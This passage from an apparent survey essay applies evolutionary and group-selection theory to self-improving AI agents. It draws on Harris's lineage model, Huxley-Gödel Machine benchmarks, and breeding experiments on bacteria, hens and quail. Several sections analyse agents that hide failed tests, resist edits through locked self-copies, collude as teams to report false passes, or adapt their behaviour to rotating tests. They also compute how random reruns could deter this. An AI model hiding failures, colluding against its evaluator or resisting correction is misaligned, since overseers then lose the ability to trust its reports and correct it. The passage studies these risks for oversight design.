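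*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) describes a cleaner test, which gives the same starting material to an earlier and a later version of a program that improves programs. STOP, a system that rewrites its own improvement code, did better after self-improvement with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. In a similar test of another system, an evolved improver finished at 0.780 and a human-built one at 0.782, a result the system's developers called inconclusive. Skill at improving programs seems to depend partly on the model that runs the code, and a few runs may be too noisy to measure that skill.

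### Harris's tree of programs

Harris models self-design as movement through an infinite tree. Each point is a program, and its branches lead to the successors it might design. Branches never rejoin, so evolution cannot return to an earlier design. Harris chose a tree because an AI may design a successor that has little in common with itself, and because the number of possible programs is effectively infinite.

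Two quantities drive the model:

- *Q*ₙₘ is the probability that program *m*, if it produces any successor, proposes program *n*. Humans do not control it.
- *f*ₘ is the fitness of program *m*, meaning the computing power that humans give to its descendants. Humans control it for as long as they control the computers, and they may base it on test results or on their own judgment.

If *y*ₘ(*t*) is the amount of program *m* in generation *t*, the next generation contains

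yₙ(t + 1) = Σₘ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t)

If a program has fitness 2 and proposes design A with probability 0.7 and design B with probability 0.3, then one unit of it leaves 1.4 units of A and 0.6 units of B. Dividing each amount by the total gives each program's share of the population.

Now start with one unit of program *n* and let *Z*ₙ(*s*) be the total amount of its descendants after *s* generations. In each generation this total grows by a factor equal to the average fitness of the descendants then alive. Harris defines the lineage exponent as the long-run growth rate per generation:

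gₙ = lim Zₙ(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞

This is the geometric mean, across generations, of the average fitness within each generation. The geometric mean of *s* numbers is the *s*-th root of their product, so bad generations lower it more than they lower an ordinary average. Suppose one lineage has fitness 1.5 in every generation and another alternates between 1 and 2. Both average 1.5, but over two generations the steady lineage grows by a factor of 2.25 and the alternating one by a factor of 2, so their exponents are 1.5 and about 1.41.

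| Generations | Steady lineage | Alternating lineage | Steady lineage's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.25 | 2 | 53% |
| 10 | 57.7 | 32 | 64% |
| 20 | 3,325 | 1,024 | 76% |
| 40 | 11.1 million | 1.05 million | 91% |

Only variation over time causes this penalty. If half of a lineage's members had fitness 1 and half had fitness 2 in every generation, its average would always be 1.5 and it would grow as fast as the steady lineage. A lineage can therefore tolerate many failed experiments at once, as long as no single experiment involves a whole generation.

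Some lineages have no exponent because their running geometric mean fitness never converges. This happens, for example, when fitness alternates between stretches at 1 and at 2, and each stretch is much longer than all the earlier ones combined. Harris then uses the upper and lower limits of the mean's swings. A lineage takes over from all its rivals if its lower limit exceeds their combined upper limit. Equal exponents don't determine the outcome. A lineage with fitness *t*/(*t* + 1) in generation *t* and one with a constant fitness of 1 both have an exponent of 1, but the first lineage's share shrinks toward zero.

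### Exponents never rise, and fitness can fall

A program's exponent cannot exceed its ancestor's. Everything descended from the program is also descended from the ancestor, so the ancestor's lineage must grow at least as fast in the long run. The exponent measures the best long-run growth open to a lineage, and each new program either keeps that potential or loses some of it. When every lineage has an exponent, any branch whose exponent falls below the original program's eventually shrinks to a negligible share.

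Harris gives an example in which the original program has fitness 1. Its children have fitness 1.5 or 0.5, and the difference between parent and child halves with each later generation. A program whose line went up once and then down has fitness 1.25, higher than the original. But its descendants can never exceed 1.5, while the line that always goes up approaches 2, so the lineage of the 1.25 program dies out. In this example, the fitter programs in any one generation also have the higher exponents, but the model doesn't guarantee this.

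The model also does not guarantee that average fitness rises. If offspring are exact copies, the Price equation with fitness as the trait shows that average fitness rises in each generation by the variance in fitness divided by mean fitness, which is never negative. Biologists call this Fisher's fundamental theorem. When programs design their successors, the transmission term returns to the equation and can outweigh this gain. In the simplest case, every program proposes exactly one successor and each successor is slightly worse, so there is nothing to select among and fitness can sink to zero. A capable AI might still design worse successors because, as Harris points out, a temporary loss of fitness may be necessary for long-term success.

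A modest safeguard limits the decline by giving every program at least a probability η of producing a child as fit as itself or fitter. The long-run geometric mean of average fitness then cannot fall below η*f*\*, where *f*\* is the upper limit of the fitness that programs in the tree can reach. With η at 10 percent and *f*\* at 2, that lower bound is only 0.2, and average fitness can keep fluctuating above and below it.

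### Locked copies

Harris gets a much stronger result from a stricter condition. A locked copy of a program has the same fitness as the original and produces only locked copies. If every program has at least a fixed probability η of producing a locked copy of itself, and reachable fitness is bounded, then average fitness approaches *f*\* and locked copies take over the population.

The proof starts with any fitness level *a* just below *f*\* and the group of all locked copies with fitness above *a*. Nothing leaves this group, and at least one line in it grows by a factor of more than *a* per generation. Programs outside the group with fitness of *a* or less can't grow that fast. Fitter unlocked programs lose at least a fraction η of their offspring to the group, so they grow by a factor of at most (1 − η)*f*\* outside it, which is below *a* if *a* is close enough to *f*\*. The group therefore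 takes over, and this holds for every level below *f*\*.

The apparent prediction that agents that preserve themselves unchanged will win follows partly from the assumption that unlocked programs can produce locked ones but never the reverse. If all programs were equally fit and 5 percent of the offspring of unlocked programs were locked, locked programs would be the majority after 14 generations. The result also doesn't require an agent that wants to persist, since a routine that copies a file would be enough.

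Locking does help near a ceiling, where most further edits can only do harm. Loops that edit only the scaffold probably have such a ceiling. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026), a frozen language model rewrote the scaffold it used to play text-based games. Scores rose on moderately difficult games but not on the hardest one, which was beyond the model's ability.

A particular locked line may still lose its share of the population. In another of Harris's examples, successive unlocked programs have fitness 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and each one also produces locked copies. Almost the whole population ends up locked, so self-preservation spreads as a trait, but copies of a later, fitter program eventually displace each locked line.

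Harris suggests that something like locking could help the overseer if people can measure an AI's true usefulness, because it stops good designs from being lost. But a locked copy also keeps any bad goal it has, and later versions can't lose that goal through editing. An archive can protect good designs without that drawback, since a stored variant can still be used as a parent even if its children perform poorly.

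The result also depends on fitness having an upper bound and on the selection criteria never changing. Without the bound, each new program may be so fit that it swamps all earlier locked copies, while most of its offspring have no fitness. Such offspring could then remain a large part of the population even as average fitness grew without limit. The model also assumes that a locked copy keeps its fitness forever, but an overseer could make it obsolete by changing the tests.

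### Capability, deception and time

Harris's finding that selection can favor deception along with usefulness rests on the locking result. Each program has one part for real capability and a separate part for deceiving its evaluators, and their contributions add up to its fitness:

f = f_C + f_D

With locking and bounded fitness, the contributions of capability and deception both approach their maximum. Because any reachable level of capability can occur with any reachable level of deception, the highest possible total combines the maximum contribution from each. The population cannot approach that total if either contribution stays well below its maximum.

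The argument assumes that capability and deception are independent, meaning that a program can have any amount of either and a deceptive program is as likely as an honest one to design a capable successor. The variant that hides its failures may violate this assumption, because it erases records that later edits could use. If deceptive lineages could reach a capability of only 7 while honest ones reached 10, selection would still favor the honest lineages with a deception bonus of 2, but not with a bonus of 4.

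Which lineage is larger depends on how long the loop runs as well as on the size of the bonus. In the earlier case, hiding failures gives a variant 11 percent more children. Suppose the two lineages start at equal size, and the true pass rate improves by 1 percent per generation in the honest lineage but only 0.5 percent in the hiding one. After 22 generations, the hiding lineage outnumbers the honest one by 3.2 to 1. By then its fitness advantage is gone, and the honest lineage overtakes it by generation 44. A loop that stopped after 20 generations would therefore produce mostly agents that hide failures. The single-agent view is right about the earlier period, and the lineage view is right about the later one.

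A population with high average fitness may still be unsafe. Harris shows that if expected usefulness is bounded and varies smoothly with fitness, it converges to its value at *f*\*. This guarantee does not hold if a single bad program can cause a catastrophe, because the population can still contain one even as the fraction of bad programs shrinks.

Harris describes the model as extremely simplified. Its programs do not communicate, form coalitions, or respond to each other or to human behavior. They also cannot change how they design successors as the population changes, which a capable agent might well do. Because branches never rejoin, lineages cannot merge or reuse one another's code. Some current loops, however, let an agent learn from another lineage's work.

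### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

In *Goedel Machines*, Jürgen Schmidhuber described an ideal program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will increase its expected future success. Such proofs are rarely practical. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) replaces the proof with statistics about the program's descendants. "Huxley" refers to the biologist Julian Huxley, who called a lineage a clade.

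An agent's clade-metaproductivity is the expected performance of the best agent that its lineage will contain when the search ends. The Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates this by pooling the tests that the agent and its descendants have taken so far and calculating the share they passed. Suppose agents A and B each have two children, and every agent takes 20 tests. A passes 12 and its children pass 8 and 9, while B passes 9 and its children pass 12 and 13. A's lineage has passed 29 of 60 tests (48 percent) and B's has passed 34 (57 percent). A rule based on the agents' own scores would favor A as the next parent, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine favors B.

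To choose a parent, the program draws a random number for each agent from a distribution that centers roughly on the lineage's pass rate and narrows as test results accumulate. The agent with the highest draw becomes the parent. This method, Thompson sampling, gives lineages with few results a chance of being chosen. The machine also treats testing and editing as separate steps, so it can stop testing an unpromising child early.

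The program still selects among single agents. It uses each agent's own results to decide which agents to test further and which one to return at the end. Until an agent has children, the program can judge it only by its own results.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues prove that a program with perfect knowledge of clade-metaproductivity could make the same choices as Schmidhuber's machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, that proofs use no resources and that every edit uses the same amount. It does not cover the working program, which estimates clade-metaproductivity by averaging past test results rather than by forecasting the best future descendant.

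They compared their machine with the Darwin Gödel Machine and with SICA, a loop that always edits the best agent found so far. The tests used about 60 tasks from each of two coding benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified (real problems from software projects) and Polyglot (exercises in several programming languages).

| | Starting agent | SICA | Darwin Gödel Machine | Huxley-Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
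| SWE-bench Verified, tasks solved | 40.0% | 50.0% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| Polyglot, tasks solved | 20.3% | 25.4% | 27.1% | 30.5% |
| Correlation with best descendant, SWE-bench Verified | – | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Correlation with best descendant, Polyglot | – | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.63 |

The correlations compare the measure that each method uses to choose parents with the score of the parent's best descendant. They support the claim that an agent's own score only weakly predicts how well its lineage will do. To avoid circularity, the researchers left the branch containing the best descendant out of the lineage estimate. But each correlation comes from a different method's own tree, and all of them give more weight to estimates based on more tests. Without that weighting, the lineage measure's lead on SWE-bench Verified shrinks, with a correlation of 0.51 compared with 0.44 for SICA and 0.41 for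 the Darwin Gödel Machine.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine solved only about two more tasks than the Darwin Gödel Machine on each benchmark. It used less processor time (517 hours against 1,231 on SWE-bench Verified), but partly because it ran tests and edits in parallel, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of choosing parents by lineage. In a longer run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, it raised a starting agent's score from 53.2 to 61.4 percent. The resulting agent solved 40.1 percent of unseen tasks from a related benchmark, against 34.8 percent for its ancestor and 39.6 percent for a leading human-designed agent using the same model.

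In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reran the Huxley-Gödel Machine with a newer model. The rerun improved the starting agent from 68.3 to 73.3 percent on SWE-bench Verified and from 50.8 to 77.9 percent on Polyglot. The Polyglot gains barely transferred, as the evolved agent did slightly worse than its ancestor on one unfamiliar benchmark and slightly better on another. Liu and colleagues then kept the rule for choosing parents but based each edit on more evidence, such as a comparison of an agent's failures on several tasks. That raised the Polyglot result to 93.2 percent. In these runs, better editing helped more than choosing parents by lineage had in the original comparison. Zhou cites evidence that evolved scaffolds can overfit and may not beat using more computing power on each task, a caution that applies to all such gains.

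Rewarding parents for their children's success can also backfire. *Organon* (2026) describes an agent that designed its own search rules. In one task, it rated each lineage by its own score or its best child's, whichever was better. This kept a parent with a result of 1.13 ahead of a candidate with 2.85 and led to the two worst results of the batch. The agent then cut the weight of children's success to 5 percent. The selection rule in *Hyperagents* doesn't credit parents for their children's success.

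Current runs are also short compared with the timescales in Harris's theorems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine limits the number of agents based on how many tests it has run, and 800 tests allow only about 55 agents. A line of descent could reach 44 generations only if almost every agent had a single child. So these experiments can test whether lineage records help find good agents quickly, but not which traits would win in the long run.

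### Bacteria that evolved a switch

For selection among lineages over many generations, the best evidence comes from bacteria. *Pseudomonas fluorescens* can form a mat on the surface of its broth if it makes cellulose. The mat creates conditions that favor mutants that make none, and these use up the oxygen, which favors surface-dwelling cellulose makers again. Barnett, Meister and Rainey, in *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, published in *Science* in 2025, turned this cycle into a contest among lineages:

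1. A single colony of one type founds the population in a glass vial.
2. After six days (three for the return to cellulose), the researchers look for mutants of the other type.
3. If they find any, one mutant colony founds the next vial.
4. If they find none, the lineage dies and a randomly chosen surviving lineage takes its place.

The experiment had four populations of eight lineages each. Two populations evolved mutation rates about 300 and 350 times higher across the whole genome, and one died out. The remaining population evolved a higher mutation rate in one gene, which regulates cellulose production. A sequence of seven DNA letters began to repeat within this gene. Gaining a copy disabled the gene and turned cellulose production on, and losing the copy turned production off again. As copies accumulated, these changes became more frequent, until the gene mutated about 10,000 times faster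 than in the ancestor. The extinction rate per switch fell from 26 to 10 percent.

A follow-up experiment showed that a change can help cells at first but later end their lineage. Barnett and colleagues started 32 lineages with one extra copy of the sequence and gave them smaller populations and only 24 hours for each switch. Most made the first switch to the required type by losing the extra copy, while others gained more copies. Every lineage that had lost the copy failed at the next switch and died. The surviving lineages ended with an average of eight extra copies, and some had 16.

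Williams's objection to group adaptations is weaker here because the lineages' success did not require cells to make a sacrifice. Each mutation leading up to the switch helped the cell that carried it by producing the type that current conditions favored. Some of these mutations also made later switches easier, and selection among lineages kept those.

The researchers acknowledge that their regime was contrived, since they enforced the death and replacement of lineages, and that such strict conditions are probably limited in nature. They expect something similar in microbes that must repeatedly escape a host's immune system. Other studies suggest that evolvability can matter without such enforcement. Akst reports in *Evolvability, observed* that the most successful strains in a long-running *E. coli* experiment were those with the greatest potential to adapt. ScienceAlert's *New evidence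 reveals evolution itself may actually be evolving* describes simulated populations that moved repeatedly between old and new environments and evolved to a point where single mutations could switch them from one trait to another.

The bacteria qualify Harris's result about locked copies. A lineage that could only copy itself unchanged would have died at the first switch, because the conditions for survival kept changing. An overseer could similarly change the tests for AI agents regularly and end lineages that failed to adapt, which would select against agents that refuse to be edited. The surviving agents would not necessarily be open to every correction, however. The bacteria evolved a fast switch between two familiar states, and agents that faced the same few tests in rotation might likewise evolve a quick way to change their behavior to suit each test.

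## The view that selection among teams can favour cooperation

Barnett and colleagues steered the evolution of their bacteria by deciding which lineages died and which took their place. Other researchers have done the same with groups of beetles, hens and quail, and in several cases the animals evolved to do each other less harm. Those experiments are the main evidence that an overseer could breed cooperative AI agents by copying whole teams. People who hold this view accept that cheats spread at the expense of cooperators within a team, but they think selection between teams can be stronger if somebody keeps the teams apart, copies the good ones and shuts down the bad ones.

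### Beetles chosen by the population

In the 1970s Michael Wade kept flour beetles in separate laboratory populations and chose which populations would found new ones by their number of adults. In one treatment he chose the largest populations, and in another the smallest. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014) reports that after nine rounds, populations averaged 178 beetles in the first treatment and 20 in the second. Wade also kept control populations, each of which founded one successor whatever its size, so that only selection within populations could act. These populations shrank from more than 200 adults to about 50.

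Cannibalism seems to explain part of the difference. A beetle that eats its neighbours gains an advantage over them, but a population of cannibals stays small. Cannibalism became more common in the populations chosen for small size, the case behind Yudkowsky's warning, and less common in those chosen for large size. The populations chosen for large size are the harder test because selection between groups had to overcome the cannibals' advantage, and the beetles in them still evolved a kind of restraint.

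*The prospects of selection for social genetic effects*, a review of livestock breeding, reports that selecting individual beetles did not change population size. It also describes an experiment on the small plant *Arabidopsis*, in which leaf area responded to selection among groups but not among individuals. According to Prosocial World, the biologist Charles Goodnight surveyed the laboratory experiments and found that selection between groups had worked in every one. These results are weak evidence of how often such selection happens in the wild. Bashey and Lively (2009) point out that in artificial selection the experimenter defines what counts as a successful group. A self-modification loop has the same feature, so laboratory results may be a better guide to AI agents than evidence from nature.

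### Hens chosen by the cage

Hens in crowded cages peck each other, sometimes to death, and egg producers usually trim the hens' beaks to limit the damage. Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, tried to eliminate the problem through selective breeding. Starting in 1982, he put each family of hens with the same father into a shared cage, left their beaks intact, and either bred from the whole family or rejected it. For comparison, he kept an unselected line with about the same number of breeders in single cages, where no hen could attack another.

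Between the second and sixth generations, annual mortality in the shared cages fell from 68 to 8.8 percent, close to the 9.1 percent among unselected hens living alone. Annual production rose from 91 to 237 eggs per hen. Most of that gain came from longer survival, which rose from 169 to 348 days, but the hens also laid more often while they were alive.

Muir's control line showed that the selected hens had come to survive in a crowd about as well as other hens did alone. It could not show how unselected hens would have fared in the crowd. Craig and Muir (1996), in a companion paper with the same main title, put three stocks into both kinds of cage, with twelve hens in each shared one. Muir, Cheng and Croney (2014), in *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*, give the results:

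| Stock | How breeders chose parents | Deaths by 58 weeks in 12-hen cages | Rank for eggs in single cages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-selected | Whole families, by results in shared cages | 20% | Second |
| Control | No selection | 54% | Third |
| Commercial | Individual output in single cages | 89% | First |

The commercial hens came from the same original stock as the other two lines, but a company had gone on selecting the best individual layers for another 20 years. They laid the most eggs when housed alone, but in shared cages most of them died and the group-selected hens laid more. Muir kept the lights bright and the beaks intact so that the hens could express their aggression fully. Mortality would normally be lower under commercial conditions.

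ProSocial World's *When the Strong Outbreed the Weak* (2016) opens with a more dramatic version of the story, in which Muir bred from the most productive hen in each shared cage and within a few generations produced birds that killed most of their cage-mates. But the company that bred the commercial line selected hens kept in single cages, where a hen can't lay more by bullying others. The company therefore never rewarded bullying directly, but it also didn't count the harm that a productive hen might do to others. A program that tests AI agents one at a time likewise doesn't measure the harm that an agent might do to others.

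Breeders now account for this harm by calculating a gene's total effect on a cage of *n* hens, which is its effect on the hen that carries it plus (*n* − 1) times its effect on each cage-mate. Suppose that a gene makes its carrier lay 10 more eggs but makes each of its eight cage-mates lay 2 fewer. Selection among individuals favours the gene, although the cage as a whole lays 6 fewer eggs. In the theory that Purdue University summarises, selection on whole groups always moves the trait in the intended direction, while selection on individuals can move it the opposite way.

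The comparison that the popular hen story describes comes from quail, which researchers selected as individuals while keeping them in groups. Muir and others kept quail in cages of sixteen and chose parents for their weight at 43 days. Weight showed no significant response when they filled the cages at random, but when each cage held half-siblings, the response was about ten times as large and deaths fell from 8.5 to 6.6 percent. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* describes a similar result from an earlier pair of quail lines. Selection that counted the birds' effects on each other produced heavier quail, while selection that ignored those effects produced no gain in weight and more deaths.

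Cooperation bred this way can be fragile. Muir told ProSocial World that one pig-breeding company succeeded with group selection until new owners discarded the lines. The owners complained that the pigs were pacifists, and that other pigs beat them up whenever farmers mixed the two. A team of AI agents that had evolved only among cooperative partners might do no better when it met agents from elsewhere.

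### Hamilton's rule and relatedness among copies

Family cages worked better than random ones because a hen that spared her cage-mates mostly spared hens with the same genes. This is Hamilton's rule at work. In symbols, a tendency to help spreads if

rb > c

where *c* is the number of offspring that the helper gives up, *b* is the number that the recipient gains, and *r* is their relatedness. Relatedness is often described as the share of genes that two animals have in common, but the rule needs a comparison with the population. Let *q* be the share of the population that carries the helping trait, and let *Q* be the chance that a carrier's help goes to another carrier. Then

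r = (Q − q) / (1 − q)

Suppose that 10 percent of agents are helpers. A helper that picks its partner at random meets another helper 10 percent of the time (*Q* = 0.1), so relatedness is zero and no benefit is large enough for selection to favour helping. If it meets other helpers 46 percent of the time, relatedness is 0.4 and the benefit must be more than 2.5 times the cost. If it helps only exact copies of itself, relatedness is 1 and any benefit above the cost is enough.

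In the two teams of ten described earlier, the share of variance between teams (0.36) serves as *r*, and the rule gives the same answer as the Price equation. Many theorists conclude that kin selection and group selection are two ways of accounting for the same change. Biologists were still debating this when Martins and Nomura (2026) published *Beyond formal equivalence*.

Exact copies of a software agent are close kin only where they compete with agents that differ from them. If every agent in the population carries the trait, *Q* and *q* both equal 1, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, and relatedness is undefined. A thousand identical agents may all help one another because their shared code makes them do so, but selection can't strengthen or weaken that habit, because the next generation will be the same whichever copies receive help. Selection starts to act only when an edit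 produces an agent that stops helping. The outcome then depends on whether the remaining helpers aid mainly each other or aid the newcomer as well.

The calculation also has to be done separately for each trait. Agents that run on the same frozen model share any habit that comes from the model, but they may be unrelated with respect to a habit written into one agent's scaffold.

Muir points out that if all members of a group are clones, selecting the best individual is the same as selecting the best group. An overseer could therefore fill each team with copies of one agent and compare agents by how they perform among their own copies. An agent that won by sabotaging its teammates would then be sabotaging its own copies. Muir adds that group selection works poorly when groups form at random. Wade's randomly composed groups still responded to selection, presumably because small groups differ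 by chance, but cages of relatives differ more.

### How many teams, and how large

According to *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, group selection is most effective when groups are small, consist of close relatives and rarely exchange members, and when no member of a failed group breeds elsewhere. These conditions seem rare in nature, but a breeder or whoever runs a self-modification loop can impose all of them.

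In 2006 the theorists Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak worked out how the size and number of teams affect the outcome. In their model, a cooperator pays a cost *c* to give a benefit *b* to a teammate. Agents with higher payoffs reproduce faster, and their offspring join the same team. Once a team reaches its maximum size *n*, it occasionally splits in two, and one of the other teams disappears to make room, so there are always *m* teams. Cooperation has the advantage if

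b/c > 1 + n/m

The condition comes from two contests that a lone cooperator must win. First its descendants must take over its own team, where each cooperator's payoff is lower than a cheat's by *c* + *b*/(*n* − 1), because a cheat has one more cooperator among its teammates. Then that team must take over the population, where a team of cooperators has a payoff advantage of *b* − *c* per member. When selection is weak, each advantage or disadvantage counts in proportion to the number of rivals, so cooperation does better than chance if

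(m − 1)(b − c) > (n − 1)c + b

which rearranges to b/c > 1 + n/(m − 2). With many teams, this is nearly the same as the shorter formula.

Under the short formula, with 20 teams of up to 10 agents, help must give the recipient more than 1.5 times what the helper gives up. With 5 teams of 64, a group size that researchers have also tried with language models, the threshold rises to 13.8 times. Under the fuller formula it is 22.3 times, and with only two teams no benefit is large enough. An overseer with room for 320 agents could divide them into 64 teams of 5 instead, which lowers the threshold to about 1.1.

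"Better than chance" is a modest standard. In a population of 200, a single new agent with no advantage has a 1 in 200 chance that its descendants will eventually take over, and the condition means only that a cooperator's chance is higher than that. The model assumes that payoffs have small effects on reproduction, that teams split so rarely that one type normally takes over a team first, and that no agent moves between teams. *The cancellation effect at the group level* identifies another assumption of such models, that every team competes equally with every other. A program that draws teams from a single archive comes close to satisfying this assumption, but a market in which neighbouring teams mostly compete with each other would not.

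The ban on movement between groups matters a great deal. Goldsby and colleagues tested it with 400 groups of self-copying programs, each of which could perform one of five logic tasks. Programs that did tasks with larger rewards ran faster and so reproduced faster within their group. At regular intervals, the researchers held tournaments among five randomly chosen groups and copied the group that performed the widest range of tasks. Groups ended up performing an average of 4.5 of the five tasks with tournaments and fewer than one without them. The average with tournaments fell to 3.0 when 5 percent of offspring moved to another group, and to 2.1 when 20 percent moved.

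Making the gaps between tournaments ten times longer, from 50 to 500 units of time, did less damage, reducing the average only from 4.7 tasks to 3.9. Selection between groups also still worked when every task slowed down the program that performed it, with an average of 3.7 tasks. These results suggest that, for an overseer, keeping teams apart may matter more than comparing them often, although the programs were far simpler than AI agents and could not set out to change teams.

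### Teams of AI agents

Weng and colleagues' program pools the experience of two parents but still selects agents one at a time. They found that pooling improved results. With the same number of agents, their method solved 71.0 percent of tasks on SWE-bench Verified and 88.3 percent on Polyglot, compared with 56.7 and 68.3 percent for a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine.

The records of the runs suggest why. Weng and colleagues identified nine important tools that agents invented during the runs. Their best agent had eight of them, and the best agent of the comparison run had five. Agents in the comparison run also invented the other four, but in branches that never led to its best agent. In a separate test, the researchers inserted bugs into agents' code. An agent paired with a healthy partner recovered after 1.4 rounds of editing on average, compared with 5 rounds for an agent working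 alone.

These gains show that sharing is useful, but not whether selection between teams can sustain it. The program collects every parent's logs automatically, so an agent gives up nothing by sharing and can't take from the pool without contributing. The pool could also spread bad habits. It contains the code changes each parent has made to itself, so a parent that had learned to leave failures out of its test report would show its partner how to do it. The trick could then pass between lineages without either one outcompeting the other. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that the process may drift in directions people did not intend and may produce systems that are hard to understand.

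Some people interested in AI safety have suggested going further and scoring agents as teams, which would apply Muir's procedure for hens to AI. Separate teams would work in isolated sandboxes, an evaluator would compare them on both safety and performance, and the program would copy the better team. Members would then have a reason to stop one another from deceiving the evaluator or deliberately underperforming. Each team could keep a shared identity after deployment, so that one member's misconduct would still count against the rest.

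Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, applies multilevel selection to companies that employ AI agents alongside people. He divides the within-group term of the Price equation into selection among people and selection among AI agents, then adds cross terms that link the success of the people to the performance of the AI agents, and vice versa. These terms express the sensible idea that an AI agent may do well by making its human colleagues better or worse at their jobs. But they are not part of Price's identity, which pairs each individual's trait with its own fitness, so Harré's equation is a model that would need testing.

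In Harré's account, rules do much to keep cheats in check. He takes these rules from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries without exhausting them. One of her principles is that penalties should start small and grow with repeated offences. Harré illustrates it with the prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate serve one year in jail each, and two who defect serve two years each. If only one defects, that player goes free and the other serves three years. Defecting therefore saves a player one year, whatever the other does. Harré adds a penalty of λ*k* years for each defection, where *k* is the number of times the player has defected before. Once this penalty exceeds one year, cooperating is always the better choice. With λ at 0.4, that happens after three defections.

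Firms with better rules then grow at the expense of others, provided that enforcing the rules does not use up the gains. Harré gives the example of an Amazon scheduling program that assigned workers shifts less than eight hours apart. The schedules complied with company policy, but absences and safety incidents rose, workers protested, and Amazon eventually abandoned the system. He interprets this as selection against bad rules. However, he chose the example after the event, and competition between firms would remove such a system only if harming workers also hurt the firm.

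### Cooperation against the overseer

Unlike Muir's hens, a team of AI agents might be able to alter the records used to judge it, and better cooperation could make it better at doing so. Goldsby and colleagues found that even the simple programs in the tournaments had adapted to how they were measured. The programs had evolved to time their tasks to the interval between tournaments, and their performance dropped when the interval changed.

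A team of ten agents might have each member run a set of 100 tests on a teammate's work and report the results. If each agent's work passes 50 tests and all ten report honestly, the team scores 50 percent. If each leaves out 10 of its teammate's failures, the team reports 500 passes in 900 tests, or 56 percent, and the program copies it more often. If the agents were competing individually, a member would lose nothing by reporting a teammate's failures and might gain by outscoring that teammate. Scoring them as a team gives agents that could have checked one another a reason to collude in hiding failures.

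Selection acts on this collusion as it does on any other cooperation. If covering for a teammate takes effort, an honest member is a free-rider, because it shares the team's higher score without helping to cover. Hamilton's rule and the Traulsen–Nowak condition then apply unchanged. Small teams of close copies, kept apart from other teams, are the best setting for both useful cooperation and collusion. Moving members between teams would make collusion harder to sustain, but it would also weaken the cooperation that the overseer wants.

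Team selection serves the overseer when a team's reproduction depends on a result that the overseer values and the members can't fake, such as whether their software works when someone else runs it. If the members supply the evidence for that result themselves, team selection rewards collusion.

Where the overseer has to rely on the team's reports, random checks can change the outcome. The overseer can easily notice omitted tests by counting the results, so a dishonest team might report failures as passes instead. Suppose the team above has 500 real passes and adds 100 false ones. Its score rises from 50 to 60 percent, which brings it 1.2 times as many daughter teams if the program copies teams in proportion to their scores. Suppose the overseer then reruns some of the reported passes, chosen at random, and bars the team from reproducing if any of them fails. Each rerun has a five in six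 chance of finding nothing wrong. Since 1.2 × 5/6 = 1, a single rerun exactly cancels the gain, and this holds however many false passes the team adds. Ten reruns would leave the dishonest team with about 19 percent as many daughter teams as an honest one.

The shared penalty also gives members a reason to police one another. If just one of the ten agents adds 10 false passes, ten reruns reduce the whole team's expected number of daughter teams by 16 percent. Selection would favour teams that catch such an agent. This works only if the agents can't predict which results the overseer will check and can't interfere with the reruns. The tests must also give the same result each time, since otherwise honest teams would suffer too.

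The same penalty discourages confession. A member that notices a false pass can protect its team by correcting it before the team submits its report, but after that, keeping quiet protects the team. An overseer could reduce the incentive to keep quiet by letting teams correct submitted reports without penalty, or by starting with small penalties, as Ostrom recommended. In a self-modification loop, however, daughter teams would have to inherit the record of past offences. Otherwise a lineage could reoffend indefinitely, with each new team receiving only the small penalty for a first offence.

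## The view that human breeders set the direction

Random checks and rules for copying teams work only if an overseer decides which agents reproduce. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich think this control is the most important fact about how AI evolves. People have bred animals and plants for thousands of years, often for traits that would be a handicap in the wild, and developers choose among AI systems in much the same way. On this view, who does the selecting and what they want matter more than whether selection compares agents, lineages or teams. In 2026, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher replied that the breeders could lose control, and the two sides debated this in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS).

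### Domestication as a kind of selection

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems will meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, but reject Hendrycks's inference that selection will therefore tend to make them selfish. The conditions also cover a farmer choosing which cows to breed, and Boudry and Friederich think only blind selection, in which nobody chooses, tends to produce selfish creatures. They argue that Hendrycks establishes natural selection in the broad sense that includes breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection.

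Their main example is dogs. Many breeds are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. All three of Lewontin's conditions held, yet selection favoured the opposite of selfishness. Other breeders selected fighting dogs for viciousness, so the outcome depends on what the breeder wants. Boudry and Friederich therefore do not equate "domesticated" with "safe", and would count AI weapons as domesticated if an army bred them to be as lethal as possible.

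Boudry and Friederich consider a population domesticated if people decide which of its members breed, and feral if it escapes that control. House cats mostly choose their own mates, so their domestication is incomplete. AI systems count as domesticated by this criterion because developers decide which ones to build, release and retire. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other language models in the wild. They say the same of evolutionary algorithms, as long as people decide when to launch, change or stop them.

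In a self-modification loop, though, a program chooses each parent, and people may never look at most of the variants. The overseer resembles a farmer who installs an automatic gate that lets any animal above a certain weight into the breeding pen. The farmer still controls reproduction, but the herd will evolve whatever traits get animals through the gate.

Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that a selfish AI might work out how people select and hide its selfishness. They reply that this assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. A Darwinian version would need each generation to become slightly more selfish without developers noticing and selecting against it. This reply is good against the claim that selection creates selfishness from nothing, but weaker against the claim that selection spreads a deceptive trait that arose in some other way, since selection always works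 on existing variation. One bad edit, with no selfish motive, is enough to produce the variant that hides its failed tests. Its descendants could then take over, as in the earlier calculation, even though the overseer's program chooses every parent.

### Darwinian spaces

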